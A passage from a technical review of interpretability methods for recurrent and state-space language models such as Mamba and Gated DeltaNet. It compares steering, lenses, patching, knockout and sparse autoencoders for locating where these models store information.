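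Steering through the recurrent state and the residual stream together generally had a slightly larger effect than using either alone, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On Mamba's survival-instinct questions, where the response was irregular, combining them slightly reduced the effect. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the residual stream already changes the state, so editing the state as well adds little. But a limit on how far steering can move an answer would produce the same pattern. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the residual edit, restoring the states to their unedited values, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

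In a separate demonstration, Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV-5 7B for a story about dogs. They made each steering vector from a single pair of instructions and added it to the state once, at the last token before the response. The vector for "Use French" minus "Write in English", multiplied by 0.5, produced a story in French. "Write about hate" minus "Write about love" produced a story about sullen dogs with charred fur. A vector for the style of a text message, multiplied by 2, produced only "U ok?" instead of a story.

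A single edit that lasts for a whole story would be an advantage over repeated residual edits, since nothing would have to run alongside the model afterwards. But the evidence consists of a few examples, with no success rates and no single residual edit for comparison. The text itself may also sustain the effect, because a language model that has written a few words of French tends to continue in French even if nothing is left of the edit.

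### How long an edit lasts

Suppose that a layer multiplies its state by the same decay factor a at every token. An edit d made once shrinks to a^k d after k more tokens. If the experimenter adds d again at every token, the total edit e follows the same rule as the state:

e_t = a e_(t−1) + d

After k more tokens this gives

e = (1 + a + a² + … + a^k) d = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) × d

which approaches d / (1 − a). The table gives the size of the edit as a multiple of d.

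| Decay factor | Once, after 20 tokens | Once, after 200 tokens | Every token, after 20 | Every token, after 200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 8.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 19 | 87 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 21 | 182 | 1,000 |

A multiplier that works for a single edit can be far too large for one repeated at every token. With a decay factor a of 0.99, a repeated edit d eventually builds up to 100 times its original size, which could easily push the state outside the range in which the model works normally. At 0.9, a single edit loses half its size in about seven tokens, so a null result may only mean that the edit had faded before the model answered. To keep the edit at a constant size, an experimenter can add d once and then (1 − a)d at each later token, which exactly replaces what decays.

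In real layers, the decay depends on the token. In the original Mamba, it also differs between the 81,920 values in a layer's state. Some parts of a steering vector therefore fade faster than others, which changes its direction as well as its length. After enough tokens, only the slowly decaying parts remain, even if they have little to do with the intended behaviour. In Mamba-2, all the values in a head share one decay factor, so the edit keeps its direction within each head, though the balance between heads shifts. In the LSTM's two number units, the decay factor stays near 1 for as long as the model needs the information.

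The same arithmetic applies indirectly to steering in the residual stream. If adding a vector to the stream at every token changes each write to the state by roughly δ, the change in the state builds up towards δ / (1 − a). Steering the stream at every token therefore also steers the state, and may change it most in layers where the state decays slowly. This makes Paulo and colleagues' explanation for the overlap plausible.

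### The Jacobian lens

To show that the state contains something the current residual vector lacks, an experimenter has to read both with the same method, or a difference might come from the method. The logit lens can't read both, because the state has a different shape from a residual vector, so the unembedding matrix can't be applied to it. Wang and Reid solved this problem with the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues had introduced in 2026 for the residual stream of transformers.

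A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If one number in a middle layer's residual vector increases slightly, each number in the final residual vector changes by some amount, and the Jacobian lists all these amounts. The lens averages them over many prompts and positions:

J_l = average of ∂Z / ∂h_(l,t), where Z = z_1 + z_2 + …

Here h_(l,t) is the residual vector at layer l and token t, and z_u is the final residual vector at token u. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_l, then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Because Z adds up many positions, the lens also picks up concepts that would affect later tokens. It doesn't have to learn from labelled examples, as a probe does, or from the model's predictions, as a tuned lens does. Wang and Reid fitted their lens to 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each, leaving out the first 16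 positions and the last.

For the recurrent state, they made two versions:

J_full = average of ∂Z / ∂s_t

J_read = average of (∂Z / ∂y_t) C_t

The full-path lens J_full includes both routes out of the state, through the current readout y_t and through the next state s_(t+1). Since the effect of s_t on a later state is a product of decay factors, J_full gives extra weight to the parts of the state that decay slowly. The readout-only lens J_read includes only the route through y_t, which can still affect later tokens through the memories of higher layers.

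Both versions turn a state into a vector in the same coordinates as the final residual vector, so a researcher can compare the two readings or add them together. Wang and Reid call the combination a joint readout. They tried a plain sum and a normalised sum that first scales each vector to length 1. A full map for a state takes far more storage than one for a residual vector. In Mamba-2 2.7B, the state map has 1.7 billion entries per layer, compared with 6.6 million for the residual map.

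### What the lenses recover

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on 551 prompts in six families: multihop questions, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association and typo correction. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept that the model should compute but needn't output. For each concept, they took its best rank in the lens's vocabulary scores at any layer. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one ranked hundredth or lower scores 0. A high score means the concept was easy to read, whether or not the model answered correctly.

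The comparison covered four models, including the single-input, single-output (SISO) and multiple-input, multiple-output (MIMO) variants of Mamba-3, a newer version of Mamba with a richer recurrence.

| Model | Families where the state beats the stream | Families where the plain sum beats the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
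| Mamba-3 MIMO 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The middle column slightly favours the state because it uses whichever state lens scored higher in each family. Wang and Reid don't claim that every difference is statistically significant. But the pattern is consistent across models, and the result is similar in the middle half of the layers alone, where both state lenses beat the stream in all six families for Mamba-2 and in every family except typo correction for the other three models.

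The Mamba-2 scores are the most detailed. The table uses J_full for the state and the normalised sum for the joint readout. The second column gives the best result from three residual lenses (Jacobian, logit and tuned), because the Jacobian lens is not the best way to read this model's residual stream.

| Task | Stream, Jacobian lens | Stream, best lens | State | State, shuffled | Joint | Joint, state shuffled |
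|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

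The state beats even the best residual lens in every family, though the margin on order of operations shrinks from 0.335 to 0.129. The shuffled columns control for size. Wang and Reid put the state's numbers in a fixed random order before applying the lens, so the lens has just as many inputs but pairs them with the wrong weights. Scores from the state alone then collapse in most families, which is good evidence that the state's advantage doesn't come merely from having 256 times as many numbers.

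Poetry is the exception, because the shuffled state still scores 0.049, about half the real state's score. In the joint readout, adding a shuffled state to the stream raises the poetry score from 0.029 to 0.092, most of the way to the 0.114 reached with the real state. Little of the apparent improvement on poetry can therefore come from the state's contents. The joint readout scores much higher than the state alone only on multihop questions, where the score rises from 0.557 to 0.679. In the other families the gain is 0.032 or less, and on association the score falls slightly.

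Removing a quirk of Mamba-2 that might hold back the residual lens doesn't close the gap. A single output coordinate accounts for 12 to 34 per cent of the lens's overall size and gives the directions for many different words a large component in common. When Wang and Reid set the lens's row for that coordinate to zero, the scores on multihop, multilingual and order of operations fell by 0.027 to 0.044, and poetry rose by only 0.016.

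Mamba-2's stream doesn't seem especially empty either. The Jacobian lens on the stream of Pythia-2.8B, the transformer of the same width, scored 0.470 on multihop and 0.324 on multilingual prompts, close to Mamba-2's figures. Pythia did much better than Mamba-2 on order of operations (0.736) and worse on association (0.008). The two models differ in more than architecture, and Wang and Reid didn't read Pythia's KV cache. Reading it might have added as much as reading Mamba-2's state did. These results support reading a recurrent model's memory as well as its stream, but they don't show that recurrence moves content out of the stream.

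### Two concepts followed through a prompt

The recovery scores give little evidence about persistence, so Wang and Reid also followed individual concepts from token to token. One prompt they gave Mamba-2 was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". Both lenses recovered the unmentioned city, Seattle, at the end of "Needle". At layer 28, the state lens then ranked Seattle first at every position to the end of the prompt. In the stream, Seattle was outside the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border" and returned to first place only at the last token.

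The case for the state predicts this pattern. Someone who checked only the stream during those middle tokens would have concluded that the model no longer stored the city. But the trace doesn't show that Mamba-2 used the city to answer. The answer, Canada, depends on Washington State, and a model could link the Space Needle to Washington without using Seattle. A slowly decaying layer would also keep Seattle readable whether or not any later computation used it.

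A second trace shows the opposite pattern. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" became prominent in the stream near the end of the prompt but stayed outside the state lens's top 100 throughout. Mamba-2 still gave the correct month number, 5. The model presumably computed the month late, when it was needed, and did not need to store it earlier. Wang and Reid chose both examples to illustrate how concepts can differ, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is. Their word lists are broader evidence that earlier content stays readable, but their edits to the state changed answers much less reliably than the recovery scores might suggest.

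### How much text the memory keeps

A lens finds single-word concepts that are close to affecting the output. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how much of the original text can be reconstructed from the memory. It uses ordinary autoencoders, without sparse features. A pretrained Mamba with frozen weights processes a passage. A second Mamba starts from the first one's final recurrent states and convolution buffers and is trained to reproduce the passage token by token. Because the states and buffers of all layers form a complete vertical cut, the second model has everything that the first could use to continue the text.

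A separate decoder was trained for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens, using models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The reconstructions were scored by their overlap with the original passage, where 100 is perfect. For the 130M model, the score fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long passages.

The losses were uneven. At 256 tokens, the 130M model scored 69.7 on web text but 41.6 on mathematics problems and only 0.5 on random sequences of numbers. For news articles of that length, the reconstructions omitted 50.8 per cent of numbers and 35.8 per cent of organisation names with the 130M model, and 22.7 and 12.3 per cent with the 1.4B model. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, compared with 65.3 for versions in Standard American English. For passages consisting of one token repeated many times,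 the decoder usually recovered the token but consistently got the number of repetitions right only at length 4.

Hossain and colleagues link these losses to the training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. The model also lost more tokens from passages it predicted less well. Mamba may learn to store common things better. Lack of space seems a less likely explanation at these lengths. If the 130M model has the same layout as the 2.8B one, its states hold about 590,000 numbers, or 2,300 for every token of a 256-token passage.

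Their evidence on where tokens are lost is unclear. In the text, they report that tokens at the beginning of a passage went missing up to six times as often as those at the end, and they cite a proof that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance. But their caption to the corresponding graph says that later positions had more errors. Exponential decay would favour the account in the text, but the experiment can't count as support for that account until someone resolves the contradiction.

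The main lesson for choosing a site is that the state's memory is selective. A probe for an account number mentioned 200 tokens ago may fail on the state because the model no longer has the number, in which case probing another tensor at the current token won't help. The study doesn't show that the state is a better site than the residual stream, since its main experiments include no reconstruction from residual vectors. Hossain and colleagues also acknowledge that some tokens may be missing because the decoder failed to recover them.

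### Whether one residual vector is a fair rival

The recovery comparison is arguably unfair, because the state summarises the whole prefix while the residual vector belongs to a single token. A summary of twenty tokens would be expected to contain more about the third token than the twentieth token's own vector does. A better comparison would be with the residual vectors at all positions so far, which are easy to record. In the Space Needle prompt, Seattle was recoverable from the residual stream at "Needle".

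Saved residual vectors may well be enough to find out whether a model ever computed a concept, and an SAE or a probe on the residual stream takes far fewer resources than one on the state. For that question, a fair test would score the residual lens by its best rank over every position as well as every layer. The state's advantage could then shrink considerably, particularly on multihop questions, where the model may compute the intermediate concept several tokens before the end.

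Only the recurrent states and convolution buffers can show what a recurrent model can still use from earlier tokens, because the model has no access to saved residual vectors. The residual vector at "Needle" shows that Seattle was available at that token, but not whether it still is. Editing the current state also takes effect immediately, whereas changing a past residual vector means rerunning the model from that token.

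### Storage that no single direction captures

Another worry is that probes, steering vectors and the Jacobian lens all assume that a piece of information corresponds to a direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports small recurrent networks for which this assumption fails. The networks were GRUs, which are simpler than LSTMs and have one memory vector. They were trained to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. They had between 48 and 1,024 units, and even the smallest repeated 95 per cent of the sequences perfectly.

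The smallest networks store each symbol along the same direction wherever it occurs, and encode its position by size. In simplified form, the memory after the sequence a, c, d might be

s = 1 × a + 0.1 × c + 0.01 × d

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The largest term dominates, so the network outputs a. It then receives a as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves c as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. To change the second symbol from c to b, an experimenter must add 0.1 × (b − c). The same direction at full size would disrupt the first symbol instead.

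The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after edits that assume a separate set of directions for each position, and after edits that take account of size. The edit in the middle row is based on the assumption that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols.

| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
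| Directions for pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 64 units, the onion edit's success rate fell to 21 per cent when Csordás and colleagues removed its learned dependence on position, so the edit had to be the right size. The memory was also hard to read. A linear probe failed, as did a small nonlinear network that tried to output all the symbols at once. Only probes that peeled off one symbol at a time succeeded.

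The main reason to think the problem may not be serious for language models is that the larger networks in the table use separate directions. Nine positions and 30 symbols require 270 distinct directions, which is a lot for 64 units but not for 1,024. The onion scheme also suits only recall in a fixed order, while a language model must retrieve items in any order. The LSTM studies also support this view, since linear probes worked and two individual units carried grammatical number. So do Wang and Reid's results, in which a linear map from the state recovered many concepts.

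Still, a language model has far more to store than nine symbols. Csordás and colleagues suspect that state-space models could learn similar schemes, but they didn't test any. A Mamba state is already a sum of decayed writes. If a token writes the same vector each time it appears, only the size of the write shows how long ago that was. With a decay factor of 0.99, neighbouring writes differ in size by 1 per cent, which is too little for peeling to work. A layer that decays quickly, or one that shrinks its writes as a passage goes on, could separate them.

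The decoder that Hossain and colleagues trained can check for information that a linear probe misses, because it reconstructs text one token at a time and receives its own output as input, as peeling requires. But training the decoder for the 1.4B model took several weeks on one GPU.

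## The case for locating the site by causal tests

A third view is that researchers should patch every candidate tensor, layer and token position, and work where patching has the largest effect on the model's answer, rather than assume a site. Arguments for the residual stream or the recurrent state start from what the architecture allows, but a trained model uses only part of that. The architecture also doesn't determine which of 64 layers handles a given behaviour, or at which token.

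Unlike a probe or a lens, patching changes the activation itself, so if the answer changes, the activation caused it. Patching also puts tensors of very different sizes on one scale, the indirect effect, which Sharma and colleagues define as

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

In the earlier example, each p is the probability of "basketball" on the Jordan prompt (clean), the Pelé prompt (corrupted), or the Pelé prompt with one Jordan activation copied in (patched). An effect of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer.

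### Factual recall in Mamba-2.8B

Patching the residual stream had identified two regions: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt after about layer 46. Sharma and colleagues then patched three tensors inside the layers, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time. The layer output had strong effects in both regions. The readout, which contains information that the short convolution and the recurrent state bring from earlier tokens, had strong effects only in the late region, as attention outputs do in transformers. The gate's effects were very weak everywhere, though somewhat stronger at the subject.

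In transformers, feed-forward outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, and many researchers take this as a sign that feed-forward layers look up the fact. No tensor in Mamba specialises in this way.

The weak result for the gate was misleading. Sharma and colleagues restored the residual vector at the subject's last token, as before, but held one of the three inner tensors at its corrupted value in every layer. This tests whether the restored information has to pass through that tensor. Up to about layer 27, blocking the gates removed a large part of the effect, more than blocking the readouts did. Blocking the layer outputs removed the most, as expected, because it also blocks the other two.

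The difference may arise because the gate acts only by multiplying the readout. If an experimenter copies only the gate from the Jordan run, the layer multiplies Jordan's gate by Pelé's readout, and the product may resemble neither run. Patching one factor of a product can therefore fail even when the model's output depends on that factor. In a gated architecture, a search that only restores activations will miss some sites that a search that blocks them would find.

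Sharma and colleagues also edited facts permanently with ROME (rank-one model editing), a technique from transformer research. ROME changes a weight matrix W instead of an activation. It treats W as a store that returns a value for each key, and adds a matrix Δ such that

(W + Δ) k ≈ v

Here k is the matrix's input at the subject's last token, and v is an output that leads the model to the new answer, for example that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England. They tried this with 2,000 facts on three matrices in each layer: one leading into the convolution, one into the gate and one out of the layer. The score combines success on the original prompt, success on paraphrases and the absence of damage to similar facts.

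All three matrices gave high scores somewhere in the early to middle layers, and the output matrix did best overall. In early layers, edits to the matrix that leads into the convolution carried over poorly to paraphrases. Edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers but often worked, even though patching alone would have ranked the gates last. Peter Hase and colleagues had already found in transformers that the places with the strongest patching effects aren't always the best places to edit.

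Linear methods may also work poorly at a causally important site. Sharma and colleagues replaced the computation from the subject's vector to the answer with one linear map and an offset, averaged over five examples. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for only 10 of 26 factual relations, compared with 11 in Pythia-2.8B.

### Implicit attention

Patching finds where information is, but researchers also want to know which token it came from. In a transformer they can block attention between two chosen tokens by setting one score to minus infinity. Mamba has no such score. The nearest equivalent comes from *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, in which Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf (2024) unrolled the recurrence into a sum over earlier tokens:

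y_t = D x_t + α_(t,1) x_1 + α_(t,2) x_2 + … + α_(t,t) x_t

α_(t,s) = C_t (A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1)) B_s

The weight α_(t,s) measures how much token s contributes to the readout at token t. It combines the write at s, the decay from s to t and the reading weights C_t. When s = t, there are no decay factors. D has no subscript because in Mamba it is learned but the same for every token.

In an example with three tokens and a single-number state, B is 1, 0.5 and 1 at the three tokens, C is 1, 1 and 2, and the decay factors at tokens 2 and 3 are 0.9 and 0.2.

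| Readout at | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | | |
| Token 2 | 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | |
| Token 3 | 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36 | 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

This matrix looks like an attention matrix but behaves differently. Its last row adds up to 2.56, whereas each row of attention weights adds up to 1, and in a real layer some entries are negative. The weight from token 1 to token 3 also depends on token 2. If the decay factor at token 2 were 0.1 instead of 0.9, that weight would fall from 0.36 to 0.04. Token 1 counts 1.8 times as much as token 2 in both lower rows, because a state with one number can't change the relative weights of earlier tokens. Mamba has 16 numbers per channel, which decay at different rates and which C_t can combine differently at each token.

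The matrix starts from x_s, the output of the short convolution, which already mixes token s with earlier tokens, and it leaves out the gate and output projection, which come after the readout. Each channel has its own matrix, 5,120 per layer in Mamba-2.8B, and averaging over channels can hide large entries of opposite sign. The entries also hold only for the text that produced them. In the original Mamba, changing x_1 also changes B_1, so the matrix can't be used to predict the effect of a different first token.

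The convolution in Mamba-2.8B prevented Sharma and colleagues from blocking single connections. They subtracted token k's computed contribution to a later readout, but the model could often still use information from token k in copying and factual recall. The convolution outputs at the next three tokens also contain token k, and because a nonlinear function follows the convolution, token k's share of those outputs can't simply be subtracted.

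They settled for a blunter test, replacing token k's input to the convolution with an average vector, which hides the token from all later tokens at once. They ran it on 700 facts, over windows of ten layers. Hiding the subject lowered the probability of the right answer most in the earliest layers, where the model presumably combines the pieces of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48. The later range fits the patching results, in which the prompt's last token becomes most influential at about the same depth. Hiding the other tokens in the early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half.

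A more exact block seems possible but would take more compute. An experimenter could run each layer twice, once normally and once with token k's convolution input replaced, and use the second run only for the chosen later token's readout. All other tokens would keep their normal values, and nothing would leak through that layer's convolution.

### Cutting single connections

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, dispute that single connections are too hard to cut. They set the entry α_(t,s) to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time and left everything else unchanged. They did this in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba (a larger model of the Mamba-1 type), and compared the results with attention knockout in GPT-2. They tested 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music, that all the models had completed correctly.

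Cutting the connections from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in every model. Other results depended on the architecture. GPT-2 relied on the relation words, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later layers. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 was also sensitive to the first token of the text.

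When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why. The cut may remove something that competes with the fact, or it may push the model into a range where its probabilities mean little. Patching in values from another prompt is less likely to do the latter than setting entries to zero.

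Endy and colleagues also used the way Mamba factorises its decay to ask which parts of the memory carry the subject. Between two tokens, the product of decay factors is

A_t … A_(s+1) = Ā^(Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t)

where Ā is a learned constant and the Δ are the step sizes, which depend on the tokens. If the step sizes add up to 10, an Ā of 0.99 preserves 90 per cent of a write and an Ā of 0.5 preserves 0.1 per cent. They sorted the features in each layer by Ā and cut the connections from subject to last token for only the slowest or only the fastest third. Cutting the slowest third had much the same effect as cutting all of them, and cutting the fastest third had little or none.

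This narrows the search, because anyone looking for a fact in the state can begin with the slowest-decaying third of the features. But the sorting doesn't account for step sizes, and a feature with a high Ā still decays quickly if the current tokens produce large steps. Measuring the actual decay on each prompt would give a better ranking.

### Information that enters the state one token late

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) located a site much more precisely in a smaller model, Mamba-370M. Its prompts name three friends and then repeat two of the names. One prompt begins with "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren" going to an office and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the right answer is Lucas. The model gets about 96 per cent of these prompts right.

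They first patched the input of each of the 48 layers at each token, using a prompt with one name changed. Layers 0 and 39 mattered most, and zeroing each layer's output identified the same two. To find which layers move information between tokens, they then corrupted the convolution inputs of all layers and restored them one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that most improved accuracy, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, but layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of them, so layer 0 seems mostly to process each token in place.

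In layer 39, the names enter the recurrent state one token late. When the model reads "Lucas and", it writes Lucas to the state at "and". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced this delay to the layer's convolution by patching its weighted terms separately. At the position just after the name, the important term was the one that brings in the previous token.

They then used this to change the answer. For each name, they averaged the convolution output at the following token over 50 to 100 prompts. To turn one name into another, they subtracted the old name's average at that token and added the new one's. The answer changed as intended more than 95 per cent of the time. This difference of two means, added once at a site located by patching, is effectively a steering vector. The task is narrow, though, because the model only has to choose among a few names.

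The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt but worked much less well for the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. Similarly, the LSTM studies found that probes for grammatical number transferred poorly between the noun and the words after it.

Wang and colleagues found the same delay in another task and another model. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. In Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, they patched the recurrent states just before the second A. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect, with a weaker one at layer 20. They traced the information in the states back to the convolution output at the token after B, which depended on both A and B.

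To predict B after the second A in the sequence A B … A, a transformer uses two attention heads. One copies information about A to B's position, and the other attends from the second A back to B. In Mamba, the convolution does the copying, but the pair enters the state at the token after B. Wang and colleagues call this the Off-by-One motif. The architecture doesn't require this delay, because the convolution at B already covers both tokens. Neither group knows why the delay develops.

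A transformer researcher would naturally edit a name at the name's own token. Whether that works in layer 39 depends on the tensor.

| Tensor in layer 39 | Where to edit a name at token t |
|---|---|
| Residual stream or convolution input | t |
| Convolution output or write | t + 1 |
| Recurrent state | t + 1 or later |
| Layer output | last token of the prompt |

An edit made before the convolution can be applied at the name token, because the convolution carries it forward, but an edit made after the convolution has to be applied one token later. Someone who added the same name vector to the convolution output at the name token would probably see almost no effect and might conclude that Mamba doesn't represent names linearly. A probe on the state right after the name could fail for the same reason.

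The delay could also mean that some of the Mamba models' late reliance on relation words in the knockout results is reliance on the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the token after the subject is "is", which counts as part of the relation. If the model writes some information about the subject to its state at "is", cutting the subject's own connections leaves that information in place, and cutting the relation's connections removes it. Nobody has shown that factual recall has the same delay, but repeating the knockout with the boundary moved by one token would be a simple test.

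### Rescaling a bottleneck layer

Each of these searches concerns a single task. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, instead looked for a site that limits the model in general. They searched Mamba-130M in three steps.

1. They split the model's weights into sparsely used components and computed an entropy for each layer, which measures how evenly the importance is spread. It peaked at layer 20 of 24, at 1.19, compared with 1.02 in the layer before and 0.92 in the layer after.
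2. Within layer 20, they combined activations across tokens, weighting each token by its implicit attention, and kept the "subspaces" whose values varied most across texts. This left 668 of 768.
3. They set each of these to zero in turn and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. Zeroing 435 of them lowered accuracy by more than 2 per cent, and zeroing another 155 made little difference.

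At every token, the edit multiplies the 435 values by 5 and the 155 by 2, so it enlarges 590 of the vector's 768 values. The edit seems to act on the layer output, although Mohan and colleagues describe the vector as the hidden state of the state-space model. This model's residual stream and layer output each have 768 values, while its recurrent state has 1,536 × 16 per layer. The results therefore provide little evidence about editing the recurrent state directly.

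The average gain across six benchmarks was 8.27 per cent. The paper's ICML abstract gives this figure for five models, and a longer version gives it for seven. Mohan and colleagues rightly chose the scaling factors on general text and didn't retune them for each benchmark.

Other figures make the gain harder to trust. On the general text used for tuning, multiplying by 5 raised accuracy only from 47.0 to 48.5 per cent. For Mamba, Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 23.32 per cent and a largest gain of 17.5 per cent, which can't both be right if they are in the same units. They report the largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in a table comparing layers, steering layer 20 leaves IFEval accuracy at 72.5 per cent, the same as without steering.

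Most surprisingly, removing layer 20 altogether raised accuracy from 63.5 to 77.0 per cent, while removing either neighbouring layer cut it to about 33 per cent. Mohan and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer forces information through too narrow a channel. That would explain why removing the layer helps, but it is less clear why amplifying most of its output should help too. Layer 20 also had the weaker of the two effects on induction in the same model, so removing it may damage abilities that this accuracy test doesn't measure.

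They also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long texts. It combines seven changes that they didn't test separately, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the bottleneck was the cause.

Rescaling also differs from the steering used in the behavioural experiments. A steering vector represents a specific behaviour, such as refusal or writing in French, and reversing its sign should reverse the effect. Multiplying an activation a by 5 is the same as adding 4a, so the added vector changes with every token and has no meaning of its own. Mohan and colleagues chose the factors to improve prediction, which makes the edit closer to a very small amount of fine-tuning. It may show that layer 20 strongly influences the output. Showing that layer 20 is a good place to steer would require adding behavioural vectors there and comparing their effects with those of the same vectors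 at other layers.

### What a search can and can't establish

The main objection to causal searches is that each result applies to only one task and one model. Names depend on layer 39 of Mamba-370M and induction on layer 17 of Mamba-130M, and a researcher studying a new behaviour has to search again. The relative depths are at least similar. The layers that pass on the subject of a fact, the layer for names and the layer for induction all fall between 67 and 81 per cent of the way through their models. In slides for their conference talk, Mohan and colleagues place the bottleneck slightly later, at 83 to 90 per cent in five sizes of Mamba. Paulo and colleagues found the largest steering effects earlier, in the middle layers, so even this rough pattern may not show where to steer.

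Searching many sites also produces chance findings. Testing nine tensors in each of 64 layers at ten token positions gives 5,760 candidates. If each had a 1 per cent chance of looking important by accident, about 58 would, so a fair comparison has to correct for this. Patching in wide windows reduces the number of candidates but locates the effect less precisely. A nine-layer window covers more than a third of a 24-layer model, so it identifies a region rather than a single site.

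The better studies give good reason to think their findings are not due to chance. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used their search to predict where and how to edit a name, and the edit worked on more than 95 per cent of attempts. Wang and colleagues found the one-token delay with a different task and model size. Chance findings from a wide search would be unlikely to pass either test. The bottleneck result has less support of this kind, because the predicted improvement is small or absent in some of the paper's own tables.

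Patching also needs two prompts that differ in a known way and an answer to measure, and better statistics won't remove this requirement. A researcher monitoring a model for behaviour that nobody has thought of yet has neither. Neither does someone choosing where to train a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder is meant to find features that no one has listed in advance.

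## The case for sparse autoencoders shaped like the state update

When patching can't show where to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can give its features the same form as what a recurrent layer adds to its memory at each token. An ordinary SAE learns vectors, which suits the residual stream. But in Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, each head stores a matrix, and each token adds another matrix to it. In *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, Young trained SAEs whose features have the same form as these added matrices. Some of the paper's claims are inconsistent with its own tables and equations.

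### What one token adds to the memory

The matrix that a token adds is an outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another. For v = (3, 1) and k = (1, 0, 2), the product v kᵀ has the rows (3, 0, 6) and (1, 0, 2). Each row is a multiple of k and each column a multiple of v, so the matrix has rank 1. A head reads its memory by multiplying the matrix by a query q, which here gives (k · q) v, always a multiple of v. The query (0, 0, 1), for example, returns (6, 2), or 2v.

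Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define the update and readout of Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Young studied most closely, as

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

Here α_t is the decay and β_t the writing strength, both between 0 and 1, and I is the identity matrix. The term in brackets erases part of what the memory holds under the new key. If k_t has length 1, looking up that key after the update gives

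S_t k_t = α_t (1 − β_t) S_(t−1) k_t + β_t v_t

When β_t is near 1, the new value replaces the old one. Mamba-2 can weaken an old value only by shrinking the whole matrix. Yang and colleagues tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could find a pass-key in a text of about 8,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time and Mamba-2 30.4 per cent.

### Three kinds of feature

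Young worked mainly with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model in which each Gated DeltaNet head stores a 128 × 128 matrix.

| SAE | One feature | Decoder numbers per feature | What the feature can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | A vector | Width of the stream | Part of a residual vector |
| Flattened state | Any 128 × 128 matrix | 16,384 | Part of a state, possibly a mixture of many writes |
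| Rank-1 features | A value direction and a key direction | 256 | One token's write |

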